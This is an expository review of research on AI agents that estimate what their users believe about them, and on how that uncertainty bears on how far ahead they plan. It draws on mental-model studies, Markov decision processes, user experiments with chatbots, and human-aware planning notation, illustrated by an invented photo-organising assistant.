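# Agents that model the user's model of them and adjust how far ahead they plan

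## The two ideas: a user's model of a system and an agent's planning horizon

An interactive agent is a computer program that acts on a person's behalf while she can watch, correct or undo what it does. It might sort her mail, arrange her photographs or edit her code. How well it does depends partly on her reactions, which depend on what she thinks it is doing. An agent that plans several actions ahead must therefore predict how she will respond to each one. One way to do this is to keep an explicit estimate of what she believes about its abilities, its goals and how it will respond to her. This estimate will contain errors, and a long plan relies on it more often than a short one.

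The two ideas come from two fields. Psychologists and designers who study human-computer interaction have asked since the early 1980s what people believe about the machines they use. Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards which actions to take) have asked how far ahead a program should plan. The two groups worked mostly separately, and both use the word "model" often, but to mean different things.

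### Who has a model of whom

Suppose a program organises a user's photo library, and its code cannot delete the original photos. The program's model of the user is its stored assumption that she likes albums sorted by year. Her model of the program is her suspicion that it may delete her originals. The suspicion is false, but she will still act on it when a folder suddenly looks empty.

Smith and Collins (1983), in *Applied Cognitive Science*, distinguished research on "mental models", which studied how a person represents a system, from research on "user models", which studied how a program represents its likely user. Faulty mental models called for teaching the person, while faulty user models called for changing the system. Their scheme does not include a system's model of the person's mental model, which an agent needs to predict how that person will react to a half-finished plan.

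Donald Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983) comes closer. Norman, a cognitive scientist, wrote t for the system a person is using and C(t) for a conceptual model of it, the accurate and complete account that a designer or teacher invents. The user's own mental model, M(t), develops through use and only has to work well enough. C(M(t)) is a scientist's conceptualisation of that mental model, or in Norman's words, "a model of a model".

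Norman learned what M(t) looks like in practice by watching people do arithmetic on pocket calculators while thinking aloud. All of them had reasonable experience with the machines, but they still pressed CLEAR several times before each problem. They did this on every type of calculator, although only the simplest type needed clearing. In the middle of a problem, the same caution made one person reluctant to clear the display for fear of wiping the registers too. Another wrote partial results on paper because she did not trust herself with the memory key. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people mix up similar devices, and that they keep up habits they know to be superstitious because the habits take little effort. These were informal observations, not an experiment, but they matter for predicting a user's reactions because people act on what they believe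 about a device, how sure they are of it, and what they believe about their own tendency to slip.

If an agent takes the scientist's place, C(M(t)) becomes the agent's estimate of what its user believes about the agent. Norman did not propose this substitution, and it makes the user's model harder to identify. He held that finding out which models users actually have requires studying them through psychological observation and experiment, but an agent at work usually has only the user's clicks and corrections.

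In a later chapter, *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman explained where the user's beliefs come from. The designer has a Design Model of the system, which the user never sees. She builds her own model by interpreting the System Image, which is everything she comes into contact with, from displays and knobs to manuals and error messages. If the system is an agent, its actions are presumably part of the System Image too, so each step it takes is also evidence she uses to work out what it is trying to do.

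Norman admitted in a footnote that "user's model" was ambiguous, since people also used "user model" for the model that an intelligent program builds of its user. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report on what software users know, attributed much of the confusion to authors who did not make clear whose model they meant and what it was a model of. The report reserved "mental model" for knowledge rich enough to "run", meaning that the user can imagine an action and work out what would follow. Many users know less than that. Some people printing files on one university's system had just memorised two long, nearly nonsensical command lines. Someone with only that kind of knowledge cannot work out from an odd first step what second step it prepares for.

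The user's model of the system is what she believes about its abilities, goals and likely behaviour, whether or not she is right. The agent's estimate of those beliefs is a second-order model. It is part of the agent's wider model of the user, which may also cover her tastes, goals and skill.

Kass and Finin (1989), in *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, listed goals, plans, preferences and beliefs as the contents of a user model. Among the beliefs they included the user's model of other agents, "including the system". They also described a help program that lacks this information. A person who knows other text editors starts using EMACS and expects it to behave like them. The program can detect her mistakes, but it often cannot give the most useful advice because it has no representation of the editor she thinks she is using.

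*Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) sorts user models by how active they assume the user is. (Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others.) In the simplest kind, the designer fixes the user's behaviour in advance. The second kind is a profile learned from data, as in most recommendation systems. A third, more demanding kind treats the user as someone who plans around a system that stays the same. In the most demanding kind, she plans around a system that she expects to adapt to her, so the system's model of the user has to include her model of the system.

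They tested this with a guessing game in which a program asked yes-or-no questions to find a word the player had in mind. One version of the program treated each answer as a plain report of relevance. The other assumed that the player was choosing her answers to steer its next question. Ten people played both versions on 20 words each and did better with the second, a difference that became statistically significant after 12 questions. The study was small and did not compare ways of planning.

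### Planning as a Markov decision process

Planning has its own standard form, the Markov decision process or MDP, which Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, spell out for software assistants. It has four parts:

- The states are the situations that can arise, such as each possible arrangement of a photo library together with the user's last click.
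- The actions are what the agent can do.
- The transition function T(s′, a, s) gives the probability of arriving in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- The reward function R(s′, a, s) attaches a number to that move, positive for a benefit and negative for a cost.

A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest average total reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the history that matters.

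In this list, the user is part of the transition function, T. When the agent moves some files and she moves them back, both events belong to one transition, so an agent that is wrong about her has the wrong T. This approach also assumes that she reacts the same way whenever the same situation recurs. If she is learning what the agent does, her behaviour changes and the agent's T goes out of date. For that reason, Gori and colleagues prefer to treat the user and the assistant as two separate decision-makers, though they concede that the general problem is then computationally intractable without simplifying assumptions.

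An MDP also assumes that the agent sees the whole state. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives observations that depend on the state but don't fully reveal it, and it has to infer from present and past observations which state it is probably in. Gori and colleagues use hidden states to represent characteristics of a user that an assistant cannot see on the screen, such as her expertise or fatigue. Her beliefs about the assistant can be represented the same way, because they affect what she will do next and the assistant never observes them directly.

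### How far ahead

Many assistants have not looked ahead at all. Gori and colleagues describe classic mixed-initiative systems as myopic. The program in such a system may step in whenever it calculates that doing so would help, but it considers only the immediate benefits and drawbacks, so it never takes an action whose value comes two steps later.

For programs that do look ahead, *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) defines a problem's horizon as the number of stages over which one evaluates the agent's performance. The number may be finite or infinite. An infinite sum of rewards can grow without limit, and the usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward a little more the later it comes:

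G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Discounting is convenient, and the same work cautions that one should check whether it actually suits the problem.

A discount factor sets a horizon indirectly. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) interprets the discount factor γ as the probability that the process continues after each step. The average number of steps is then 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This formula gives a rough range rather than a cut-off, since at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps further away still keeps about 35 per cent of its weight.

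Changing the discount factor γ alone can change what an agent does. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent stands at a fork where the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The branch's discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which peaks at 12.5 when γ is 0.5. The value is almost zero when γ is near 0, because the agent hardly counts the 50, and when γ is near 1, because the loss cancels the gain. The agent therefore goes right for middling values of γ and left for very low and very high ones. A planner that looks a little further ahead may thus incur a loss that a more short-sighted planner would have avoided.

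*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two meanings of "horizon" that this report has so far used one word for. The evaluation horizon is the period over which the results count. It is part of the problem, so the planner cannot change it. If the user will judge her photo library by whether she can find things in it next year, next year counts however far ahead the program plans. The planning horizon is a setting of the planner, namely the number of future steps, or the discount factor γ, that it uses to choose its next action.

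When an agent's model of the world is correct, the best planning horizon is the evaluation horizon, and the only reason to use a shorter one is to reduce computing time. But programs usually estimate the model from data. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe a common method, which is to compute a policy as if the estimate were accurate. Jiang and colleagues call this certainty-equivalence control and show that it can give better results with a shorter planning horizon, because a long one overfits the errors in the estimate.

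Run length is the number of actions an agent takes before control returns to the user, and it is separate from the planning horizon. An assistant can plan ten steps ahead but stop after the first so the user can review it. Another can plan only one step at a time but take fifty steps before the user has a chance to respond. An observer who counts only the actions between pauses will misjudge how far ahead each assistant plans.

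### The photo assistant

An invented example combines the two ideas. A photo assistant can remove duplicate shots, which takes one step and is worth +3. Or it can reorganise the library in two steps, first emptying the old folders into a holding area and then filing everything into new albums. The reorganisation is worth +10 if the user approves the second step. But the library looks worse after the first step than it did before, and if she undoes that step the result is −6. With a planning horizon of one step, the assistant doesn't count the +10.

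Whether the assistant gets the +10 depends on how the user interprets the empty folders. She approves with probability 0.9 if she knows that the first step is preparatory, and 0.2 if she thinks it is an error. These acceptance probabilities, the chances that a user follows a suggestion or lets an action stand, are a rough proxy for her understanding and trust. The screen is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from her model of the assistant, which the assistant can only estimate.

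The claim connecting the two ideas is that the less sure an agent is of how its user understands it, the shorter its plans should be. This sounds like common sense, but it needs testing because it is an inference from work on separate subjects. Jiang and colleagues ran their experiments on randomly generated decision problems that involved no people, and the calculators Norman studied did not plan. No published system seems to fully combine the two ideas.

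A weaker claim is easy to mistake for this one. If the assistant has good evidence that this user will take the first step for an error, it should settle for the tidy, but in that case it is fairly sure how she will react. The original claim is about an assistant that cannot tell which of the two users it has. Even then, it is unclear why the assistant should shorten its plans any further, because an agent that weighs both possibilities correctly has already allowed for its doubt. It might do better to ask her. A fair test would hold the payoffs fixed, vary only how well the agent knows what its user believes, and measure which planning horizon served her best over the full evaluation horizon.

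## What people believe about the AI systems they use, and how those beliefs change

An agent that estimates what its user believes needs evidence of those beliefs, which is hard to get even for researchers who can stop people and question them. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes the very different methods researchers use to study people's mental models of AI systems. Some researchers interview people or ask them open questions. Some ask people to think aloud, or to explain the system back as if teaching it. Others use comprehension scales, or have people predict what the system will do, draw it, or sort cards. Each method assumes something different about what a mental model is, so the results are difficult to compare.

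Prediction tests are probably the most useful of these for an agent that plans, because it needs an estimate of what its user expects to happen next. A user might explain poorly how her photo assistant recognises duplicates and still correctly predict which shots it will pick.

Asking a user about her beliefs can also change them, because it is difficult to measure a mental model without influencing it (Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu, 2024, *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*). If the photo assistant asks its user whether she worries about her original photos, she may start to worry about them. Interviews and probing questions, which *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) lists as the typical methods, also interrupt her work. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) proposes a less intrusive source, the record of what people do while they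 play a game with an AI. An agent would still have to infer which belief led to a given move.

### How accurate users' beliefs are

Sanchez and colleagues give an example of a false belief that can cause harm. Programmers list files in a file called .gitignore to keep them out of the shared record of a project. A user who thinks that a coding agent cannot read the listed files may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company. Errors like this seem to be common. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a paper on long-term use of language models, states that users' ideas about what these systems know and how they fail are often technically inaccurate.

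A belief can also be right about a system's behaviour and wrong about the cause. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) argues this about AI companions, chatbots designed for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. The paper is conceptual and has no participants. Users correctly notice that the companion adapts to them, but they may infer that the relationship has changed the companion itself, as it has changed them. The system stores text about the user and feeds it to a language model that stays the same. A user with this mistaken belief could still predict the companion's next reply quite well, but would presumably be less prepared for what happens when somebody edits or deletes the stored text.

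More use does not necessarily bring more accurate beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a survey by Colombatto and Fleming (2024), which found that most people in a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and that frequent users did so more. The correlation does not show whether use encourages the belief or the belief encourages use, but it gives no support to the idea that people lose the belief with experience.

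The evidence on what makes people change their beliefs about an AI is mixed. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* reports that players in a cooperative word-guessing game, studied by Gero and colleagues (2020), tended to revise their model of the AI when it did something anomalous. But *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* cites research on forgiveness in which people who saw a machine as a social actor that can make "missteps" forgave its errors. They kept their model of the machine despite evidence that should have made them doubt its reliability. If both findings hold, an agent can't infer its user's beliefs from its own mistakes alone, because the same error may lead one user to check everything from then on and leave another's trust unchanged.

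People's beliefs about an AI system can change without them using it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants watched a short video about language models before answering a survey. One version of the video explained how the models produce text. All participants rated how far such systems have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Presenting the systems as companions affected the ratings. New users may therefore come to an agent with beliefs they took from someone else's description of it.

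It is less clear which users are most inclined to see a mind in an assistant. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, but only with simulated users. Language models played both sides of 23,400 conversations. The researchers gave the simulated user one trait at a time and measured the share of that user's messages that treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by asking what it thought. Nine of thirteen traits raised the share, and attachment anxiety raised it most, by 13.4 percentage points.

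These numbers may not apply to people. Telling the simulated user that it had little experience of AI raised the share by about as much as telling it that it had a lot. The results also depended heavily on which model played the user. Yan and colleagues offer the results as hypotheses for human studies.

### Three versions of a travel chatbot

Vanderlyn and colleagues measured with human participants how much users differ and how far one short session changes their ratings. They recruited 66 people online and analysed 63 of them, who held 188 dialogues. Each person used one of three chatbots that answered questions about reimbursement for business travel. All three worked from the same tree of questions and answers, which experts in the subject had written:

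- The fixed version went through the tree step by step and asked every question on the way.
- The FAQ version matched the user's question to the closest entry and answered at once.
- The adaptive version had learned, by reinforcement learning, which entries to show and which to skip, depending on how the user phrased her input. Vague questions tended to bring follow-up questions, and precise ones a direct answer.

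Each participant had three tasks. The first covered a general topic, the second was a specific question, and the third was a question whose answer depended on details of an imagined trip, for example how much one can claim for accommodation in France when staying with a brother. Participants rated eight expectations about what a chatbot can understand and how it will answer, both before and after the dialogues.

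Participants shared no single expectation, and sizeable minorities disagreed with even the popular ones. One participant would write as if to a real person, while another would type key terms. Some expected general information like that on a company's website, and others expected advice on their own case.

These differences affected how well people did. Users who expected a long exchange or a personalised answer succeeded less often with the FAQ version than users who did not. With the fixed version, users who expected to be able to start from a general question did better than those who thought they needed a specific one. Vanderlyn and colleagues report that each of the eight expectations had a statistically significant effect on at least one measure. But they tested eight expectations on five measures for three chatbots, which makes 120 comparisons, and about six would pass their threshold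 by chance. Since 27 passed, the general result looks sound, though some individual effects may not be.

The adaptive version did best overall:

| | Adaptive | FAQ | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful dialogues | 77% | 57% | 44% |
| Success when the answer depended on personal details | 58% | 25% | 23% |
| Average number of turns | 7.4 | 2.3 | 13.3 |
| Usability score | 62.8 | 57.7 | 36.9 |

Its lead in successful dialogues was statistically significant against both other systems, but its lead in usability was significant only against the fixed version. Ratings of trust and reliability did not differ significantly among the three.

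FAQ users' ratings changed substantially over sessions that averaged about 20 minutes. Their agreement that they could ask a vague question and get help narrowing it down fell by 2.35 points, and their expectation of a long exchange fell by 1.52. Among users of the adaptive version, only two ratings changed significantly, both in its favour. These users became less convinced that they had to ask specific questions and more inclined to expect personalised answers. Ratings of the fixed version did not change significantly, but 8 of its 22 users thought that it could not understand their input. Vanderlyn and colleagues suspect that these users had low expectations, which their experience confirmed.

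These shifts may overstate how much people's beliefs about chatbots changed, because the first survey asked about chatbots in general and the second asked about the chatbot the person had just used. Someone who still believed that most chatbots ask follow-up questions would have given a lower rating to one that never did.

The adaptive chatbot learned to choose its next move from the user's wording, also without a second-order model. Designers can evidently fit a system to its users' expectations this way, at least when the system only has to choose how much to ask before answering.

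### When an update makes a correct belief false

Even a user's accurate model of a system can become wrong overnight if the developer changes the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), whose subtitle refers to a trade-off between performance and compatibility. Vanderlyn and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that adaptation can damage the partnership between person and system when it does not match what the person expects.

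A better system can give a worse result. Suppose that the photo assistant proposes 100 deletions, 50 of them portraits and 50 screenshots. It is right about all the portraits but only 30 of the screenshots, so its accuracy is 80 per cent. Its user has learned that it errs only on screenshots, so she approves the portraits without looking, checks the screenshots and catches all 20 mistakes. Then an update makes the assistant right about 45 of each, which raises its accuracy to 90 per cent. She keeps her old habit and catches the five mistaken screenshots, but she loses five portraits she wanted to keep, whereas before the update she lost nothing.

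The example also shows a weakness of acceptance probability as a measure of how well things are going. She still accepts every portrait deletion, so an agent that tracked only her approvals would detect no problem. To detect the problem, it would need to represent both that she trusts it with portraits and that its own update has made this trust excessive.

Vanderlyn and colleagues contrast their favourable result with the harm that Bansal and colleagues reported. The two results are compatible because the travel chatbot's users had only just started using it, so they had no well-tested beliefs about it for the adaptation to disrupt. Users of a system that changes after months of use would have such beliefs.

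### The mutual theory of mind framework

In the update example, the user's beliefs shape her corrections, and the assistant would normally learn from those corrections. Most research looks at one side of this loop at a time. In *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication*, Wang and Goel (2022) propose a framework for studying both sides together. It has three elements: each party interprets what is on the other's mind, each gives feedback through words or actions, and the two shape each other's interpretations through that feedback (mutuality).

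The process has three stages. First, the system interprets the user from what she says or does, and responds on that basis. Then the user recognises from the response how the system has understood her, and forms a view of what it can do and how it works. Finally, she reacts, and the system revises its interpretation. Wang and Goel add that the system should tell her about the revision, because otherwise her picture of the system will be out of date.

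With the photo assistant, this might begin when the user moves three beach pictures into one folder. The assistant concludes that she wants albums by place and proposes one for every town she has visited. She sees from the proposal what it thinks she wants, and may also decide that it can't tell a holiday from a work trip, so she rejects the proposal and types "holidays only". If the assistant then changes its plan without showing why, she may keep typing two-word commands even though it could have understood a full sentence.

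Wang and Goel report that people use simpler commands when they believe a chatbot cannot understand complex language, and that a chatbot may give simpler replies when it interprets a person's needs as simple. We can infer that these two habits can sustain each other. A user with a low opinion of the system gives it simple commands, which lead it to give the simple replies she expected. An agent without a second-order model would assume that her commands are simple because her needs are.

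The interpretations can be recursive. Wang and Goel's own studies concentrate on what they call second-level theory of mind, which for the system amounts to a second-order model. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024) explores mutual theory of mind through fictional scenarios. Its definition includes the AI's second-order model, the person's understanding of what the AI knows about her, and the ability of both to update through interaction.

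The framework describes a process but does not give a rule for how much a belief should change after one action. A planner would need such a rule, or data to learn it from.

### What students' questions were related to

In *Towards Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction*, Wang, Saha and colleagues (2021) studied how students perceived Jill Watson, a virtual teaching assistant that answered practical questions about a course in an online class forum. It ran for 10 weeks in a class of about 376 students. Every two weeks, the researchers asked students how human-like, intelligent and likeable they found it.

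The researchers then measured several language features of the students' questions to Jill Watson and used them in linear regressions to predict the class's ratings. Wordier questions were associated with lower ratings. Ratings were higher when questions were easier to read, more positive in tone or more varied, and when students adapted their questions more to the agent's replies. The students' view of how human-like and intelligent the agent was also changed significantly over the weeks, so a single survey at the start of the course would have become outdated.

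This supports the idea that an agent can learn something about its user's beliefs from what she types, without interviewing her. But the ratings are general impressions. A student may find an assistant intelligent and still have no idea whether it can tell her the date of the exam, and her belief about that determines whether she will check its answer. The regressions also describe the opinion of a class, while a personal assistant has to be right about one person. And a long question might indicate either a low opinion of the agent or a complicated problem.

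### Working alongside an agent

Some experiments test whether people and agents work better together when they understand each other better. Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people work in real time with an agent driven by a large language model on a task in a shared workspace. According to *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025), giving the agent a theory-of-mind capability made no significant difference to the team's performance, two-way communication sometimes lowered it, and participants reported a greater mental workload. Yin and colleagues think what mattered was that people understood the agent better.

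One explanation is that in a real-time task every message takes seconds that the person could have spent on the work. If so, the result may not apply to an assistant that sorts photos while its user is at lunch.

*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) reports a larger experiment, with 279 participants after exclusions. Each participant played a worker walking towards one of several stations. The agent inferred from the worker's path which station it was and brought the right tool. In two of the three conditions, participants could see which station the agent had inferred. Everyone played four scenarios of rising difficulty, three times each. Seeing the agent's belief improved how people perceived the collaboration but not how well they performed.

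Both experiments suggest that better mutual understanding doesn't automatically give better results. They are weaker evidence about long plans, because fetching a tool is a short job with an obvious purpose, and a player who misunderstands the fetcher soon sees what it brings. The user whose agent has just emptied her folders must wait longer to see why, and she can undo the whole plan before then.

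### Is "theory of mind" the right description?

Yin and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to say an AI system has a theory of mind. In their view, researchers have observed the system predicting behaviour, and it has no experience of mental states from which to understand anyone else's. The usual tests come from child psychology, and a language model can pass them by reproducing patterns from its training text. A pass is therefore little guide to how the system will behave with a real person. In a test by Gu and colleagues (2024), which Yin and colleagues cite, GPT-4 correctly answered about 90 per cent of questions about mental states but only about 50 per cent of questions about what the person would do next. Yin and colleagues want researchers to stop asking whether a system understands false beliefs and instead measure how it changes people's behaviour in joint work.

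GPT-4 is an old model, but it isn't clear that newer models have closed the gap between knowing what someone believes and using that knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that language models match people on static tests, but that the connections between their representations of beliefs and their planning remain brittle. This is a serious problem for an agent that is supposed to plan around its user's beliefs.

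The argument about experience is a weaker objection, because a second-order model estimates the user's beliefs and can be useful whether or not the agent has any inner life. Yin and colleagues accept that systems which track beliefs and predict behaviour have a theory of mind "in a narrow technical sense", and they recommend Wang and Goel's framework as the better way to study them.

Measuring joint work is useful, but it cannot by itself show whether a second-order model helps. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that work together, warns that neither better coordination nor accurate prediction of a partner's ongoing action is necessarily evidence that an agent attributes mental states. The adaptive travel chatbot had a higher success rate than the systems it was compared with, yet it did not attribute mental states. To find out what the second-order model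 contributes, researchers would have to remove it, leave the rest of the agent unchanged and see whether the joint work gets worse.

Modelling what users believe about an assistant may also have a benefit that ordinary tasks would not show. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that an account of why people act could help a machine in rare situations, where past behaviour gives little guidance. Cuzzolin acknowledges that how this would work is an open question, since the machine has to build the account from observed behaviour too. Still, a half-finished reorganisation is a rare situation for most users. An assistant that has only a record of its user's past clicks has no data on how she reacts to a screen full of empty folders. If its model of her includes the suspicion that it deletes originals, it has at least some basis for predicting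 that she will press undo.

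## How an agent represents the user's model of it

To predict that its user will press undo, the photo assistant must represent what she believes about it. Many user models cannot represent such a belief. Çelikok and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user model, which they call levels. Suppose the assistant proposes an album for each town the user has visited, and she rejects the proposal. The assistant would treat this rejection differently at each level.

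- **Fixed behaviour (level 1).** The rejection changes nothing. The model may still be elaborate, for example a full simulation of human cognition, but it allows little for differences between people.
- **A passive profile (level 2).** The assistant lowers its estimate of how much she likes albums by town.
- **A user who plans around a static system (level 3).** The assistant asks what she is trying to achieve. Perhaps she is building her own albums and the new ones would get in the way.
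- **A user who plans around an adaptive system (level 4).** She may quite like the albums, but reject them because she expects the assistant to learn from it and stop making one for every weekend trip.

Only a level 4 user model contains an agent that adapts. A level 3 model could treat a user's fixed belief, such as a suspicion that the assistant deletes originals, as part of the static system she plans around. It could not include her expectations about how the assistant will respond to being corrected, because those expectations assume that the assistant adapts.

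One version of the word-guessing program that Çelikok and colleagues tested used a level 4 model of the player. The program was a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the results which is best. The level 4 version modeled the player as someone who predicted which word the program would ask about next after a "yes" and after a "no", then gave the answer that led to the more useful question. The model of the player therefore contained a small planning problem, which in turn contained a copy of the bandit algorithm.

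The extra detail makes the user model harder to learn and makes the program depend on the user understanding it. If the photo assistant's user cannot tell how the assistant will react to a rejection, she cannot use rejections to steer it, and a level 4 model will misinterpret her clicks.

### Beliefs inside beliefs

The richest representation is the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP. An ordinary POMDP keeps probabilities for things the agent can't observe directly, and an I-POMDP adds the other party's goals and beliefs to them. The photo assistant would keep probabilities for what the user wants, what she believes about the library and what she believes about the assistant, which can include what she thinks it believes about her.

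The assistant predicts the user's next action by working out what someone with her presumed beliefs and goals would do. This can help it distinguish between different reasons for the same action. She might reject the town albums because she dislikes them, or because she thinks the assistant has mistaken her for a keen traveller and wants to correct it. In the second case, she might accept the same albums next month if she thinks the assistant no longer believes this.

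Çelikok and colleagues call the computational complexity of such agents a large challenge. For example, suppose the assistant considers ten possible versions of what the user believes about it. If each version also includes one of ten ideas about what the assistant believes about her, there are 100 combinations, and another layer of ten makes 1,000. For each combination, the assistant has to solve the user's planning problem to predict what she will do, and it has to repeat this at every step of its own plan.

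### The notation of human-aware planning

Research on human-aware planning, in which an agent plans with people's mental models as well as its own, mostly uses a flatter representation. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, give each model its own symbol. The superscript shows whom the model describes, with R for the robot or other agent and H for the human. A subscript shows who holds it, and a tilde marks an estimate:

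- Mᴿ is the agent's own model, which it plans with.
- Mᴴ is the user's model of her own abilities and goals.
- Mᴿₕ is the user's model of the agent.
- M̃ᴿₕ is the agent's estimate of Mᴿₕ, which makes it the second-order model.

Each model is a complete planning problem with five parts: the facts that can be true or false, the available actions, the starting situation, the goal, and the cost of each action. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

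In the photo assistant's own model, Mᴿ, emptying a folder moves its photos to the holding area. In the user's model of the assistant, Mᴿₕ, the same action deletes the originals. If the assistant has a good estimate of her model, it can run its plan in both. The plan ends with a tidy library in its own model but destroys the library at the first step in hers. The assistant can therefore identify the step that will alarm her and the belief that causes the alarm.

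The agent uses this representation to predict which plans the user expects. Sreedharan and colleagues define a plan's explicability by its distance from the nearest plan the user expects, measured for example by cost or by the actions used. But much of their work assumes that the human watches the agent without intervening. An assistant whose user can press undo also needs a rule for estimating how likely she is to do so given how surprised she is, and the notation does not include such a rule.

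The representation can also include what the user can see. A sensor model maps each action and the situation it produces to an observation, and two actions may produce the same observation. For example, if a folder looks the same whether the assistant moved its photos or deleted them, the user cannot tell which happened, even if they know exactly what the assistant can do.

Someone has to write down all these facts and actions in terms that describe both the agent's model and the user's. Records of the user's own work are not enough to fill in her model of the agent. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a person's past behaviour gives information about Mᴴ, and that only some people assume a robot works just as they do. For example, a log of how the user sorts photos by hand does not show whether she thinks the assistant would delete them.

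*A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) adds M* to the notation, a model of the true task that neither party knows. This matters because the agent can be wrong about itself. Suppose a backup service deletes any photo that leaves its folder, and the assistant's model doesn't include the service. The user's suspicion is false according to the assistant's model but correct according to M*. An assistant that treated every difference between her model and its own as her error would try to talk her out of a justified fear.

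### Uncertainty about what she believes

The simplest use of this notation assumes that the agent knows the user's model of it exactly. Sreedharan and colleagues relax this assumption with an annotated model, which lists the conditions the agent is sure are in the user's model separately from those that may or may not be. With k uncertain conditions, there are up to 2ᵏ possible versions of the user's model.

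In one example, a robot searches a damaged building on behalf of a commander outside. The commander has the original blueprint, but some corridors have collapsed and others have opened up. The robot is unsure about four of her beliefs: whether each of two paths is usable, whether the robot can use its hands, and whether it needs its hands to clear rubble. She could therefore have any of 2⁴, or 16, models.

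The agent can assign a probability to each uncertain condition. Suppose the photo assistant thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its user believes emptying a folder deletes the originals, a 0.6 chance that she knows a filing step comes next, and a 0.8 chance that she thinks she can undo. If these are independent, the probability that she believes the originals will be deleted, doesn't know about the filing step and doesn't think she can undo is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 2.4 per cent.

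Multiplying like this is correct only if the three beliefs are independent, which they probably are not. A user who fears that the assistant deletes originals is presumably more likely than other users to doubt that undo will restore them. The formula may therefore underestimate how common the most worrying combination is.

The number of versions also doubles with each uncertain condition, so 20 conditions give more than a million. Instead of checking every version, Sreedharan and colleagues build two extreme models. In the easiest, every uncertain helpful effect is real and every uncertain obstacle is absent. The hardest model reverses both assumptions. If the agent can carry out its plan in the hardest model, it can do so in all of them. If no better plan exists in the easiest model, none exists in any other, because the easiest model permits every plan that the others permit. A plan that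 passes both tests is optimal in every version of the user's model.

Passing these tests shows that a plan will make sense to the user whatever she believes, at least if she expects the optimal plan. If a plan fails, the tests don't show how likely she is to misunderstand it. Knowing that probability would help an agent choose between a long plan and a short one.

### User types and acceptance probabilities

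An agent needs much less memory and computation if it sorts users into a few types. Gori and colleagues give the example of an assistant that stores one pattern of behaviour for experts and another for novices, classifies each new user as one or the other, and predicts her actions from the matching pattern. Types can differ in what they believe about the assistant as well as in skill. In the photo example, the user who understands the first step is one type and approves with probability 0.9, and the user who doesn't is another and approves with probability 0.2. The assistant only has to store how each type behaves and the probability that the user belongs to it, but it will be wrong about a user who fits neither type.

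The simplest representation is a single acceptance probability. If the two types are equally likely, the average probability is 0.55, and the reorganisation is worth 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 6 = 2.8 points. This is slightly less than the 3 points for removing duplicates, so the assistant removes duplicates.

If the assistant had kept the two types of user separate, it could also have calculated the value of knowing which one it has. Reorganising is worth 8.4 for the user who understands, and removing duplicates is still worth 3 for the user who doesn't. Choosing correctly for each gives an average of 5.7, which is 2.7 points more than acting on the single number. A question that reliably revealed the type would be worth asking if it lowered the score by less than that. An assistant with only the figure 0.55 cannot calculate this gain, because the average doesn't show how the two users differ.

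A single number may be enough to represent the user's model of the agent when the agent makes a one-step suggestion that the user can accept or ignore. It is less suitable for a plan of several steps, where the user's reaction to the first step is evidence of how she will react to the next.

### The user as a second decision-maker

All of these representations need a place in the agent's planning problem. Gori and colleagues provide one by modelling assistance as a partially observable stochastic game. This is a POMDP with more than one decision-maker, each with its own observations, actions and rewards. They divide the situation into a task state, a user state and an assistant state. A round has four turns, shown here with the photo library:

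1. The user observes part of the situation and updates her internal state. She sees the empty folders and becomes more suspicious.
2. She acts, which changes the task state. She might press undo.
3. The assistant observes part of the result and updates its own internal state.
4. The assistant acts, which changes the task state again.

The user's beliefs about the assistant belong in the user state, which the assistant cannot see. The assistant's estimate of those beliefs, its second-order model, belongs in the assistant state. Gori and colleagues give an example with the same structure, though they do not work through this case. A language-teaching program estimates how likely a student is to remember each word and uses the estimates to plan which words to show before an exam. The student's memory is in the user state, and the program's estimate of it is in the assistant state. If the program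 instead estimated the student's beliefs about the program, that estimate would be a second-order model.

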